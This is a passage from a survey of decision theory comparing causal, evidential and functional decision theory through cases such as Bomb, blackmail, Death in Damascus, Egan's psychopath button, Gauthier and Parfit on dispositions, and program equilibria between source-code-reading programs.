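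Demski says the two sides disagree about what counts as the same decision problem. If we told a follower of CDT or EDT only that one box will kill her and the other costs $100, she would regard this as the same problem as Bomb. An FDT agent would regard it as a different problem, because it leaves out how she came to face the boxes. MacAskill's intuition is about the act of taking Left with the bomb in front of her, which ends her life horribly and gains her nothing. Demski's is about the policy of taking Left, and people with that policy nearly always survive and keep their $100. Both observations are true and neither writer denies the other's, so neither intuition refutes the other.

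### Blackmail and procreation

Schwarz, who had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, presents two more cases in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In one, you have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if it became public, and a single $1 payment to a blackmailer would keep it secret. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but not infallible. You will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing wouldn't deter anyone. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane, because you are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be.

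The verdict depends more than it first appears on the size of the losses and the accuracy of the blackmailer's predictions. Suppose ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000. A policy of refusing then costs $1,000,000 times the chance that the blackmailer wrongly expects you to pay, while paying costs about $1. So even FDT recommends paying unless that chance is below about one in a million. No human blackmailer predicts that accurately, so a reader who imagines a realistic one will judge that you should pay, which is correct under FDT.

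Schwarz admits that he can't prove his verdict from premises that both sides accept. He also questions the claim that FDT agents do better. Among people who are actually being blackmailed, he argues, those who pay do better than those who refuse. FDT looks better only if we also count the people who were never blackmailed because they would have refused. He adds that someone can resist blackmail without FDT if she is proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in. For her, refusing has the best consequences, so CDT recommends it. This matters for interpreting people's verdicts, because a reader who admires the person who refuses may be imagining that kind of pride.

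In Schwarz's other case, you are deciding whether to have children. You know that having them would make you miserable, but you value existing, even miserably. You also believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, you probably wouldn't exist, so FDT recommends having them. Schwarz concludes that FDT agents have much worse lives here than CDT agents.

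That is true of people who already exist and have the same kind of father. But if everyone in a family followed CDT, the father would have had no children, which would be worse for you by your own values. As with blackmail, we get opposite results depending on whether we compare only the living or also count people who would never have been born. In Bomb and blackmail, however, someone predicted you. Here FDT makes you choose as if you were also settling what your father did, although he wasn't predicting anyone and probably had different beliefs and information. FDT's verdict therefore assumes that the two decisions count as the same output of the same procedure, and its defenders have no agreed way to tell whether they do.

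*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) argues that Bomb is a blackmail case. In its example, a criminal considers encrypting a company's data and demanding $100 to restore it. He loses money if he attacks a company that refuses to pay, so he attacks only if he predicts payment. Once in a trillion trillion times, he wrongly predicts payment from a company that would refuse, and the company loses its data. The post treats this loss as a normal downside of a good policy. It says that critics judge the decision by what happens in that branch, while defenders judge the policy as a whole.

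The comparison makes FDT's advice easier to understand, but it adds an opponent with an interest in the outcome. The company defeats the criminal by refusing to pay, whereas the predictor in Bomb is long dead and wants nothing, so there is nobody to defeat. Game theory also doesn't clearly favour refusal. One of its standard requirements is that a strategy should remain the best choice at every point the game might reach, and refusing to pay after the attack fails that requirement. Demski says that FDT drops the requirement and CDT keeps it, so calling Bomb a game doesn't settle the original disagreement.

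### Keeping a commitment

FDT's advice is less startling if it amounts to doing now what it would have been good to commit to earlier. Followers of every theory can see the point of binding themselves. A CDT agent in the desert would gladly sign an enforceable contract to pay the driver. A commenter on MacAskill's essay pointed out that even a completely selfish person would want, before opening her eyes in Bomb, to bind herself to taking Left. On this reading, the person who takes Left understands what the bomb will do but keeps to a plan that it would have been good to make beforehand.

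But in MacAskill's story she never made the commitment. Wei Dai replied to the commenter that a selfish person could reasonably say she should take Right because no commitment exists. He didn't know how to answer her without showing that her selfishness is a mistake. Anyone who defends the commitment reading therefore needs to explain why a commitment you would have been wise to make should bind you when you didn't make it. We don't usually think it would. If you didn't sign a contract last year, you owe nothing under it, even if signing would have been wise.

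Timing is another difficulty, because a commitment can influence the predictor only if it comes before the forecast or if the predictor examines something that will lead to it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that CDT advises an agent to stop following CDT in future dilemmas but to keep following it in any that have already begun. In Bomb, the predictor died long ago, so by causal standards the agent is too late to gain anything by committing herself.

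If the hitchhiker has time to commit, her case no longer clearly separates FDT from CDT. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion asked why deciding to follow FDT should count as a way of binding yourself if other psychological methods don't. If the hitchhiker can make herself into someone who will pay, CDT recommends doing so in the desert, and she gets her ride. If she can't, resolving to follow FDT won't save her either. The remaining question is whether paying in the city is then itself rational or only the result of an earlier rational act, which is close to the dispute over Spohn's toxin drinker.

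The commitment reading also doesn't make the verdict on Bomb much easier to accept. Most people think you should keep a promise to pay $1,000 to someone who saved your life, but few would think you should burn to death to keep a promise meant to save you $100, even if you had really made it.

### A failure rate of one in a trillion trillion

Defenders of FDT also object that Bomb, as described, almost never happens. Demski says that FDT gives the situation only a trillion-trillionth of the weight when choosing a policy, so it is no surprise that the policy does badly there. Bentham's Bulldog answers that the rarity doesn't matter, because the agent is in the situation and needs to know what to do. He seems right that a theory of rational choice should give good advice in rare situations too. But rarity can also make a case hard to imagine accurately, which makes the reader's verdict on it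 less reliable.

The predictor's note causes part of the trouble. Commenters on the 2025 post observed that if she always left a truthful note, an agent could do the opposite of whatever it predicted, so she would be wrong every time, contradicting her stated failure rate. If the bomb and a truthful note would be there whatever the agent was going to do, the bomb doesn't depend on the agent's decision procedure, and FDT recommends Right. *Pragmatic FDT* repairs the case by having the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing the note. She leaves both the note and the bomb if she forecasts Right, and neither if she forecasts Left. Drescher's version of transparent boxes makes the same repair. The repair shows that the problem lies in MacAskill's wording.

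The problem with the failure rate is harder to fix. Suppose you would take Left, and before seeing the boxes you thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that the predictor was a fraud who always plants a bomb and leaves the same note. Once you see the bomb, fraud is about a billion billion times more likely than an honest mistake. More importantly, this doubt makes FDT recommend Right too. If burning to death is as bad as losing $10 billion, a one-in-a-million chance of fraud gives the Left policy an expected cost of about $10,000, compared with $100 for Right.

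To disagree with FDT about Bomb, a reader therefore has to be almost perfectly certain of the story, which nobody is about anything a stranger tells them. People can say that they accept a failure rate of one in a trillion trillion, but it is doubtful that they can keep their usual caution from affecting their verdict, especially when the alternative is a horrible death. *Pragmatic FDT* makes a related complaint about cases in which one payoff matters far more than the other, such as Bomb and Schwarz's $1 blackmail, because fear tempts the reader to take the safe option.

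A milder case can avoid both problems. Suppose Left contains a $1,000 fine instead of a bomb, Right still costs $100, and the predictor fails once in a hundred times. A policy of taking Left costs $10 on average, so FDT recommends it, even to an agent who can see the fine. One in every hundred people with that policy would pay $1,000 to avoid paying $100. This is easy to imagine, and a small doubt about the predictor doesn't matter, because FDT recommends Left until her failure rate reaches about 10 percent.

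Many people would probably still pay the $100, for MacAskill's reason that the fine is there and Right costs less. If so, the objection to FDT doesn't depend on an unimaginably low failure rate. But taking Left now looks less like insanity than like the stubbornness of someone who won't pay a blackmailer, which people sometimes admire. The horror of Bomb therefore seems to come mostly from the prospect of burning to death, and the milder case better shows how strongly people object to following a good policy when it has turned out badly.

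## Cases where leaning towards an act makes it look worse

In Newcomb's problem, the surer a follower of CDT becomes that she will take both boxes, the surer she is that the opaque box is empty. She still gets $1,000 more by taking both, so she has no reason to change course. In other cases, the more she leans towards an act, the worse it looks under CDT, so she has a reason to change course and may go back and forth without settling on anything. Critics of CDT consider these cases better evidence against it than Newcomb's problem, because even a committed two-boxer may think that what CDT recommends in them is wrong.

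### Death in Damascus

The best-known early case, in Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), is based on an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo overnight, and Death finds him there. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

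Now suppose the man knows how Death works. Weeks ago, Death predicted which city the man would be in on a certain day and wrote it in an appointment book. The man dies if he is in that city on that day, and otherwise he lives. Death's predictions are highly reliable, and nothing the man does now can change the entry.

In the Death in Damascus case, if the man thinks Death's appointment book probably lists Damascus, he should go to Aleppo according to causal decision theory. But once he expects to go to Aleppo, he has evidence that the book lists Aleppo, so he should stay in Damascus. Once he expects to stay, Aleppo looks better again. Philosophers call this decision instability.

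Levinstein and Soares give a version with numbers in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. The agent values her life at $1,000, fleeing costs $1, and Death is a perfect predictor. If she is initially 90 percent sure that she will stay, she is also 90 percent sure that Death will be in Damascus. Under CDT, staying is then worth 0.1 × $1,000 = $100 and fleeing is worth 0.9 × $1,000 − $1 = $899. This makes her less sure that she will stay, which makes fleeing less attractive. If she revises her opinion gradually, she reaches a point where the two acts are equally good. With *d* as her probability that Death is in Damascus, that point is

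$$1{,}000(1-d) = 1{,}000d - 1, \quad \text{so } d = 0.5005$$

This is a deliberative equilibrium, where further thought gives her no reason to change her mind. She is then almost equally inclined to stay or flee, and CDT permits either. Under EDT and FDT, she should stay, because she will die wherever she goes and staying saves a dollar. Levinstein and Soares find it odd that a theory would let her pay to die in Aleppo. Causal decision theorists can correctly point out that if she stays, she would have lived by fleeing, but she also knows that if she does flee, she will die in Aleppo.

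### The psychopath button

In Damascus the two options are nearly symmetrical, so few people feel strongly about which city to choose. *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (Egan 2005) describes a case with a more definite verdict. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He thinks the world would be much better without them, but he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and he would much rather live in a world with psychopaths than die. Egan says it would be irrational for Paul to press it.

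Let pressing be worth +10 to Paul if he is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, and let not pressing be worth 0. If *p* is his probability of being a psychopath, CDT values pressing at

$$10(1-p) - 100p = 10 - 110p$$

Paul at first thinks he is probably not a psychopath. If *p* is 5 percent, pressing is worth +4.5 and CDT recommends it. If leaning towards pressing then raises *p* to 90 percent, pressing is worth −89. The two acts are equally good when *p* is 1/11, or about 9 percent.

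Egan used to be a causal decision theorist, and he still thinks that one should smoke in the smoking lesion case. His objection uses CDT's own idea that one should do what one expects to bring about the best results. Not pressing the button protects Paul if he is a psychopath, whereas giving up smoking does nothing to protect a person who has the lesion. Pressing is evidence about *what pressing would cause*. Egan argues that CDT ignores this evidence because it weighs the possible causal arrangements by how likely Paul thinks they are before he takes his own act into account. CDT therefore tells Paul to press the button, even though he would confidently expect to die if he pressed it.

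Egan illustrates the same mistake more starkly with an infallible oracle who predicts that a rabid dog will bite you. The sensible response is to get vaccinated and wear thick clothes. You already know that poisoning the neighbours' dogs to escape the bite will fail, but Egan thinks CDT can recommend it because your earlier beliefs about dogs and poison suggest that it would work. He concludes that both EDT and CDT are wrong, but has no alternative theory to offer.

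### Letting beliefs settle

Causal decision theorists can reply that CDT takes the evidence into account once Paul has it. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, says that CDT's advice always depends on the agent's *current* beliefs, and that Egan wrongly applies its advice for one state of mind to a later one. Armendt was discussing another of Egan's cases, in which Mary wants to shoot her rival but knows that most people who shoot have a lesion that ruins their aim. The reply works equally well for Paul's button.

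To see how the advice changes, suppose for simplicity that nobody who refrains is a psychopath and that 90 percent of people who press are. The probability that Paul is a psychopath is then 0.9 times the probability that he presses.

| Paul's probability that he will press | His probability of being a psychopath | Value of pressing under CDT | CDT's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +10 | Press |
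| 5.6 percent | 5 percent | +4.5 | Press |
| 10.1 percent | 9.1 percent | 0 | Either |
| 100 percent | 90 percent | −89 | Refrain |

Egan's verdict fits the bottom row, where the reader imagines Paul about to press. Armendt objects that stopping there is arbitrary. If Paul then decides to refrain, he has reason to think he is not a psychopath, and pressing looks good again. A reader who imagines him at that moment could just as well conclude that he should press.

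But the two stopping points aren't equally bad. If Paul is sure he will refrain, he expects to miss a benefit of 10, whereas if he is sure he will press, he expects to be 89 worse off than if he refrained. He can foresee both facts before he starts deliberating, so someone who favours refraining need not have stopped at a random moment.

As Armendt describes their views, Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce both hold that a rational agent should decide only once she is in equilibrium. Joyce's reason is that an agent should use all the relevant information she can get for free. Her current preference between the acts gives her free information about whether she is a psychopath, so she should keep taking it into account until it stops changing her opinion. Armendt thinks this requirement is too demanding, because deliberation takes time and working out the equilibrium can be hard. On his view,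 CDT's recommendations are correct at every stage of deliberation, and someone who sees that a problem is unstable may simply pick an act.

None of this yields Egan's verdict, because the acts are tied at equilibrium and Joyce therefore permits Paul to do either. Levinstein and Soares say that Joyce's version of CDT comes close to the right answer, since Paul ends up about 90 percent sure that he won't press. But this confidence is a prediction about what Paul will do, and the tie gives him no reason to prefer refraining. Levinstein and Soares also object that agents who sometimes take the risky act in such cases do worse on average than agents who never do. With the figures above, if one in ten people like Paul presses, the group loses about 9 units per person, whereas people who always refrain lose nothing.

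Lewis defends two-boxers by saying that they never had a chance at the million. That defense doesn't apply to most of the people who press the button, because nine in ten of them could have lived by refraining. A causal decision theorist can only add that everyone who refrained could have gained 10 by pressing.

Schwarz discusses the idea that decision theory should recommend a state of indecision instead of an act. Paul can't rationally decide to press, because once he did, refraining would look better, and he can't rationally decide to refrain either. This describes his state of mind well, but the button does nothing while he hesitates, so staying undecided has the same result as refraining.

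The approach also assumes that Paul can assign a probability to his own choice while he is still making it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Isaac Levi denied this because he thought deliberation crowds out prediction. Joyce answers that a person may sensibly have opinions about any event, including her own acts. Joyce seems right that people often have such opinions, as when someone expects to give in to temptation. But if Levi were right, Paul could never revise the 5 percent he started with, and CDT would still recommend that he press.

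### Defending the unpopular verdict

Some philosophers think Paul's case doesn't count against CDT even if CDT does recommend pressing. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* calls pressing "a seemingly absurd act that almost certainly results in your death", but argues that the case is no counterexample, given what causal decision theorists already accept about Newcomb's problem. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, similarly argues that if Newcomb's problem doesn't refute CDT, Egan's cases don't either. Ahmed defends EDT, so he isn't trying to rescue CDT, but he thinks Egan's cases add nothing to the argument against it.

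A two-boxer disregards what her choice indicates about the contents of the opaque box, because her choice doesn't affect them. Pressing the button doesn't make Paul a psychopath, so by the same standard he should use his initial probability that he is one.

The parallel is weaker if she takes both boxes because of dominance. Nozick's friend, who can see inside the boxes, would advise her to take both whatever he saw. A friend who knew whether Paul was a psychopath would tell him to press the button if he wasn't and to refrain if he was, so Paul can't predict the advice without deciding how likely he is to be a psychopath. A person can therefore take both boxes and refuse to press the button without contradicting herself, but CDT's formula alone can't justify both choices.

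Wedgwood takes roughly this position in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*. He finds Egan's counterexamples compelling and develops a new theory that accommodates them while staying as close to CDT as possible.

### EDT and FDT on the button

EDT gives Egan's verdict without adjustment. Given that Paul presses, he is 90 percent likely to be a psychopath, so pressing is worth −89 and refraining is worth 0. Paul doesn't have to work through any cycle, because EDT evaluates each act on the supposition that he does it.

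An evidentialist who relies on the tickle defence has to be careful here, however, because if Paul can tell by introspection whether he has a psychopath's desires, pressing gives him no further evidence. If introspection leaves him 5 percent sure that he is a psychopath, the value of pressing under EDT is also +4.5.

*Egan and Agents* proposes a modified EDT to fit both Egan's verdict and the usual verdict about medical cases. Its medical example works like the smoking lesion. Coco craves chocolate because he is about to get a migraine, which the chocolate doesn't cause. Under the proposal, an agent who knows that EDT would mislead him in this way should pretend that the bad condition is equally probable whichever act he chooses. Coco then eats the chocolate, whatever that probability is.

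This works for Coco because eating is better for him with or without the migraine, but it wouldn't be enough for Paul. If he assigned the same probability to being a psychopath whether or not he pressed, the answer would depend on whether that probability was above 1/11. To get Egan's verdict, the modified theory must count the evidence that pressing gives Paul but ignore the evidence that eating gives Coco. Yet in both cases the act is a symptom of a condition that it doesn't cause. The relevant difference seems to be that Paul's act makes his condition deadly. That difference is causal, so it is awkward for an evidentialist to rely on it.

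FDT's answer depends on what a psychopath is. Levinstein and Soares suggest that psychopaths are simply people who would act in certain ways in certain circumstances. What Paul would do depends on his decision procedure, so he would be a psychopath if its output were "press", and he therefore refrains.

They acknowledge in a note that psychopathy could instead be treated as a condition that sometimes controls behaviour directly, bypassing the agent's reasoning, which is how they treat Mary's lesion. In their version, 20 percent of people have the lesion, hitting the target is worth 10, and missing is worth −30. Whenever Mary's reasoning has any control over what she does, shooting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = +2, so FDT recommends shooting. The correlation between shooting and the lesion comes from people whose reasoning was bypassed, so she should ignore it.

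If psychopathy worked like that, FDT would tell Paul to press at a 5 percent probability, as CDT does. So the popular verdict supports FDT only if readers think of psychopathy as a matter of how someone decides. Many probably think of it as a disorder that people are born with. Levinstein and Soares also defer less to intuition about Mary than about Paul. Egan thinks shooting is as irrational for Mary as pressing is for Paul, but they say her case is underspecified and that shooting is correct in their version.

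### Whether the agent may toss a coin

The man in Damascus might leave his choice to chance. According to Armendt, William Harper observed in 1986 that a 50-50 gamble between the two cities is a stable choice, although neither city is. The gamble gives the man an even chance of surviving if Death can't predict the outcome, but he still dies if he chooses by some mental trick that feels random and that Death can predict. Paul Weirich described a version in which Death punishes gamblers by finding them wherever they go, much as Nozick's predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who chooses at random. Armendt warns against claiming to solve a problem by adding an option that wasn't in it.

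In 2014 Ahmed used the option of randomizing to object to CDT. In his case, which Levinstein and Soares discuss, travel is free and the agent can buy a truly random coin for $1. Death has predicted whether she will buy it, but he can't predict how it will land. She is certain to die without the coin and has a 50 percent chance of living with it.

Under CDT, she should not buy the coin. Whatever probability she gives to Death being in Damascus, at least one city offers her a 50 percent or better chance of survival, so going there is worth at least $500. The coin also gives her a 50 percent chance but costs $1, so buying it is worth only $499. Buying it doesn't change where Death is, so it has no further value under CDT.

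Levinstein and Soares doubt that even firm defenders of CDT would turn the coin down. Their doubt seems justified, and the case for buying the coin doesn't require Death to predict perfectly. If he were right about people without coins only 60 percent of the time, 40 percent of them would survive, compared with 50 percent of coin-buyers. EDT recommends buying whenever his accuracy exceeds 50.1 percent.

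A random device is less useful to Paul than to the man facing Death. Death's predictions are accurate only when the man chooses for himself, so a coin breaks the connection between his choice and Death's, but nobody is predicting Paul. A die that presses the button one time in six gives him a sixth of the benefit and a sixth of the danger, and we aren't told whether only a psychopath would roll it. If rolling it were no evidence that he is a psychopath, even EDT would recommend it when his probability of being one is 5 percent. EDT would then rank a device that pressed 99 times in 100 higher still, though most readers would suspect that only a psychopath would use such a device.

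### Whether the evidence is firmer than Newcomb's problem

Levinstein and Soares argue that unstable cases are better data than Newcomb's problem because they produce more agreement. What little is known about the button supports them. Egan reports that nearly everyone he asked thought pressing was irrational, and *Egan and Agents* mentions informal polls in which philosophers untrained in decision theory strongly agreed. These were conversations, not experiments, but nobody has reported anything close to that level of agreement about Newcomb's problem. The agreement also carries more weight because Egan and Wedgwood reached the verdict while sympathetic to CDT, whereas a one-boxer's verdict on Newcomb's problem usually comes from someone who rejects it.

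The agreement doesn't extend to all of Levinstein and Soares's cases. In Death on Olympus, the agent can go to Damascus or Aleppo for free, or pay to climb Mount Olympus, where anyone who dies gets to talk to the gods. The payoffs are as follows.

| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| She goes to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| She stays in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
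| She climbs Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Death always predicts correctly, so climbers get 500 and everyone else gets 0. EDT and FDT recommend climbing, and CDT forbids it because going to either city is better than climbing, wherever Death is. Climbing is therefore the counterpart of taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Anyone who takes both boxes because of dominance has the same reason not to climb, so this case is no stronger as evidence than Newcomb's problem. Ahmed's coin is different because neither city is always better than buying the coin, so a two-boxer can buy it without giving up the dominance principle.

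The button case has its own weakness, because readers may refuse to press for reasons consistent with CDT. Egan's story gives no figures, and few people would take even a 5 percent risk of death to improve the world. If dying is worse than −190 on Paul's scale, he should refrain from the start under CDT, before he learns anything from his own leanings. Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, argues that risk aversion may also explain some of the discomfort with CDT's advice here. A risk-averse person gives the worst outcome more weight than its probability warrants, and causal decision theorists can either build that into their theory or explain it away as they do elsewhere. According to Armendt, Joyce also suspects that framing and loss aversion affect the verdicts.

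Mary's case gives this some support. Egan assigns it equal stakes, 10 for a hit and −10 for a miss, and he admits that some people have no clear intuition that she shouldn't shoot. The two stories differ in other ways, including how strongly the act indicates the bad condition, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A better test would keep the probabilities of the button case and remove the deaths. Suppose pressing pays $10 to people without a certain harmless gene and costs $10 to people with it. You think you have a 5 percent chance of carrying the gene, but 90 percent of those who press turn out to have it. Pressing looks worth $9 at first and −$8 once you are sure you will do it. Risk aversion should matter much less at these stakes, and people's ideas about psychopaths can't affect the answer. If we again assume for simplicity that nobody who refrains has the gene, the equilibrium is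 a 56 percent chance of pressing, which is too high to bring CDT close to Egan's verdict. If most people still refused, even when asked to imagine that they had already decided not to press, it would be hard to explain their verdict by fear or by the point in the decision they had imagined.

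## Comparing a person's choice with the design of a program

People who disagree about Newcomb's problem often agree about a closely related case, in which you write a program to choose the boxes for you. A predictor reads the program, forecasts its choice and fills the opaque box accordingly. You keep whatever the program wins. People usually say you should write a program that takes one box, and FDT's defenders argue from this that a person facing the boxes should also take one.

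Even a causal decision theorist would write the one-boxing program, because what you write affects what the predictor puts in the box. If the predictor is right 90 percent of the time, writing a one-boxer has an expected value of $900,000 under CDT, and writing a two-boxer has an expected value of $101,000. The same figures apply to a person's own choice between one-boxing and two-boxing under EDT, but not under CDT.

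### From a good program to a rational choice

To get from a conclusion about which program to write to one about what a person should do, the argument needs another premise: an act is rational in a situation if and only if the best program for an agent who might face that situation would choose it. The best program is the one with the highest expected payoff, judged before the predictor examines anyone.

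FDT's defenders accept the premise mainly because they think a theory of rationality should be judged by how well its followers do. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* quotes the passages in which Yudkowsky and Soares say so. In one, they suggest that followers of all three theories would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, since FDT agents get more of what they want. They think it would be strange if parents had to hide the textbooks that teach the correct theory. They limit the claim to "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves, but they can't define this class exactly.

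FDT also makes the premise look almost trivial, because on that theory a deliberating agent settles the output of a procedure wherever it runs, much as a programmer does. Abram Demski adds that anyone who poses a decision problem should give a definite account of how agents get into it. A programmer would ask for such an account anyway. Demski also holds that we should judge agents by how well they do under that arrangement.

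The daughter example is less persuasive than it looks, because it concerns which news would be good. Joyce would take both boxes but would be delighted to learn that he had taken one. MacAskill points out that a parent's hopes also depend on what the parent knows. If his daughter might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope that she follows EDT. If he knew she didn't have it, he would hope that she follows CDT, presumably so that she could enjoy smoking. If the world burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would hope that she follows a different theory.

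MacAskill's main objection is that a standard for judging acts differs from a procedure for choosing them. The standard of success in chess is checkmate, but players win more often by following rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. He takes CDT and EDT to be standards for judging acts, so he finds it odd to treat FDT as their rival if FDT describes the best procedure to have. He prefers to apply CDT separately to acts, rules and characters. Defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma can then be the right act even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be, for example because other people can tell what you are like. He sees no contradiction in a rational disposition sometimes producing an irrational act.

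He also doubts that the best program would follow FDT. He argues that no brain could do the calculations of any of the three theories from moment to moment, and that the best procedure would be a messy collection of shortcuts suited to the agent's world and computing power. His doubt seems right even for Newcomb's problem alone, where a one-line program that always takes only the opaque box does as well as one that follows FDT. The programmer's answer therefore supports taking only the opaque box but leaves the choice of theory open.

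### Gauthier and Parfit on dispositions

Philosophers debated this premise long before FDT. David Gauthier held in 1986 that a disposition to choose is rational if the person who has it can expect to do at least as well as with any other. He called this "utility-maximization at the level of dispositions" (quoted in Greene 2018, *Success-First Decision Theories*). Gauthier also thought that whether an act is rational depends on whether the disposition behind it is rational. So if people make bargains with you only because you are disposed to keep them, it is rational to keep one even when breaking it would benefit you more.

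Derek Parfit replied that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. In his best-known example, a robber threatens a man's children to make him open a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but that doesn't make the crazy things he does under its influence rational.

Chappell's *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* adapts another of Parfit's stories. Tom always carries out his threats, and everyone can see this. He straps on a bomb and threatens to blow up himself and his neighbour Joe unless Joe shines Tom's shoes. Joe complies, then takes a pill that makes him visibly disposed to ignore all threats. Tom sees the change and leaves him alone, until a mental glitch makes him threaten Joe again. Joe ignores the threat and they both die. Chappell concludes that Joe was wise to acquire the disposition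 but foolish to act on it.

Chappell also imagines a demon who tortures anyone who is rational enough. People would be better off irrational, but nobody would conclude that irrational acts had become reasonable. A commenter replied that this case is irrelevant to theories like FDT, which are meant for situations where outcomes depend on what you would do and not on why. This answers the demon case, but it doesn't apply to Tom, who responds only to what Joe would do. If Tom's glitches are rare enough, Gauthier's view and FDT both imply that Joe is right to ignore the last threat. Someone who finds that absurd will probably find FDT's advice in Bomb absurd too.

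Yudkowsky holds that a rational agent never envies other people their mere choices. He thinks two-boxers do envy the one-boxer's choice, and he counts this against two-boxing. Chappell answers that a two-boxer really wants to have been disposed to take one box when the predictor examined her, and then to take both. The wish is coherent, although it amounts to wishing that the predictor had got her wrong. Another commenter made a similar point about Joe, who benefits from Tom's *belief* that Joe will ignore threats, but not from ignoring one.

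### Greene's experiments

Preston Greene, who later helped run the game-show experiments on lay people, proposes judging decision theories by their results. He compares a decision theorist to a researcher testing medicines, who varies the treatment, holds other influences fixed and sees how patients do. The decision theorist does the same in thought, working out the results from the description of the case.

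Greene takes inspiration from the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people to name heads or tails, with a prize if a partner in another room named the same side. Standard game theory gives no reason to prefer either side, and choosing at random wins half the time. Most people say heads and do much better. Schelling concluded that a rule that works this well is rational, even if nobody can derive it from axioms.

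Greene says the result in Newcomb's problem depends on what the experimenter varies. If they vary the *act* and hold fixed everything it doesn't cause, including the contents of the box, two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers. If they vary the *decision theory* and let the predictor examine each agent, those whose theory recommends one box usually get the $1 million.

| Case | Best result when the act varies | Best result when the theory varies |
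|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take one box |
| Transparent boxes | Take both boxes | Leave the $1,000 |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Smoke |
| Ahmed's coin, which Death can't predict | Unclear, perhaps don't buy it | Buy it |

The lesion case has the same result in both columns because neither Susan's act nor her decision theory affects whether she has the lesion. Greene regards this as a better reason for her to smoke than the intuition alone that she should. An evidentialist could run a third kind of experiment, varying the act and letting the forecast vary with it. This experiment would favour taking one box in the standard problem and both boxes when they are transparent.

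Decision theories are supposed to advise agents on the basis of their beliefs, which may be false. In his original story, Nozick stipulates only that the agent has great confidence in the predictor, so one-boxers wouldn't necessarily get rich. Greene therefore stipulates, for the purpose of the experiment, that the agent's probabilities match the real chances. He also excludes problems, such as Chappell's demon, that reward people for the theory they hold instead of for what they do. He keeps Newcomb's problem because the predictor rewards predicted one-boxing, whatever theory leads to it. For the same reason, Greene thinks causal decision theorists should stop complaining that the predictor rewards irrationality and admit that on their view rational people end up worse off.

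Greene favours varying the theory because he finds it odd that being rational should hold anyone back once we have removed differences in luck, ability and accuracy of belief. This feeling, which many people will share, restates Gauthier's side of the dispute more than it supports it. The result also depends on when the experimenter assigns the theories. If she assigned them after the predictor had filled the boxes, agents given a theory that recommends two-boxing would earn $1,000 more. The result in the table requires agents to have their theories already when the predictor examines them, and someone standing in front of the boxes can no longer arrange that.

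### Programs that read each other

Being believed and being sincere can come apart for a person like Joe. They can't for a program whose text everyone can read. Suppose two people play Lewis's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma by submitting programs, and that each program receives the other's source code before it chooses. One player submits this:

```
if other_program == this_program:
    leave the $1,000
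else:
    take the $1,000
```

If the second player submits the same text, both programs leave the thousand and each player gets $1,000,000. If she submits anything else, the first program takes its thousand, and she gets $1,000 at most. Neither player can do better by changing programs alone, so the pair is an equilibrium. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named this a program equilibrium in 2004. Two programs that always take the money also form an equilibrium, in which each player gets only $1,000. Readable code therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

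The matching program defects if the other player's text has even one extra space. Caspar Oesterheld, a decision theorist, described a more tolerant design in 2019. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies what the opponent does. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates without simulating its opponent, and all the others copy it. If ε is 1 percent, this takes about 100 runs on average. The two programs always cooperate, even if different people wrote them in different languages.

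In the earlier case of exact copies, neither copy's choice affects the other's, and CDT recommends taking the thousand. Here, the text that a player submits affects what the other program does. A causal decision theorist who expects her opponent to submit the matching program should therefore submit it too, because it gains her at least $999,000, and she can reach this conclusion without any view about correlation or logical dependence.

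Being readable also differs from being predicted in Newcomb's problem. The predictor responds to the agent, but the agent can't make her choice depend on the forecast, whereas each program can make its choice depend on how the other one works. A predicted person might also act differently from the forecast, but a program can't depart from the text it shows if the rules guarantee that this text is what runs. It can compare texts, find a match and then take the money only if its text already includes that step, in which case its double takes the money too.

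These programs are a good reason to write cooperative programs when other people will read the code, but they don't give a person any reason to cooperate with someone who can't see how she thinks.

### The designer acts before the forecast

Causal decision theorists have an obvious objection to the argument from programs, which is that writing the program causes the forecast and choosing a box does not. In Pearl's notation, with a predictor who is right 90 percent of the time, the programmer faces

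$$P(\text{full} \mid do(\text{write a one-boxer})) = 0.9, \qquad P(\text{full} \mid do(\text{write a two-boxer})) = 0.1$$

whereas the person in front of the boxes faces

$$P(\text{full} \mid do(\text{take one})) = P(\text{full} \mid do(\text{take both}))$$

Suppose instead that the predictor examined you, the programmer, yesterday, forecast which program you would write today, and has already filled the box. Under CDT, you should now write a two-boxer. Under EDT, you should write a one-boxer, and under FDT you should too if the predictor worked from a model of your reasoning. People who take both boxes in the standard problem have no reason to write a one-boxer here. So writing a one-boxer is uncontroversial only when you write the program before the prediction, and the reason is that CDT then supports it.

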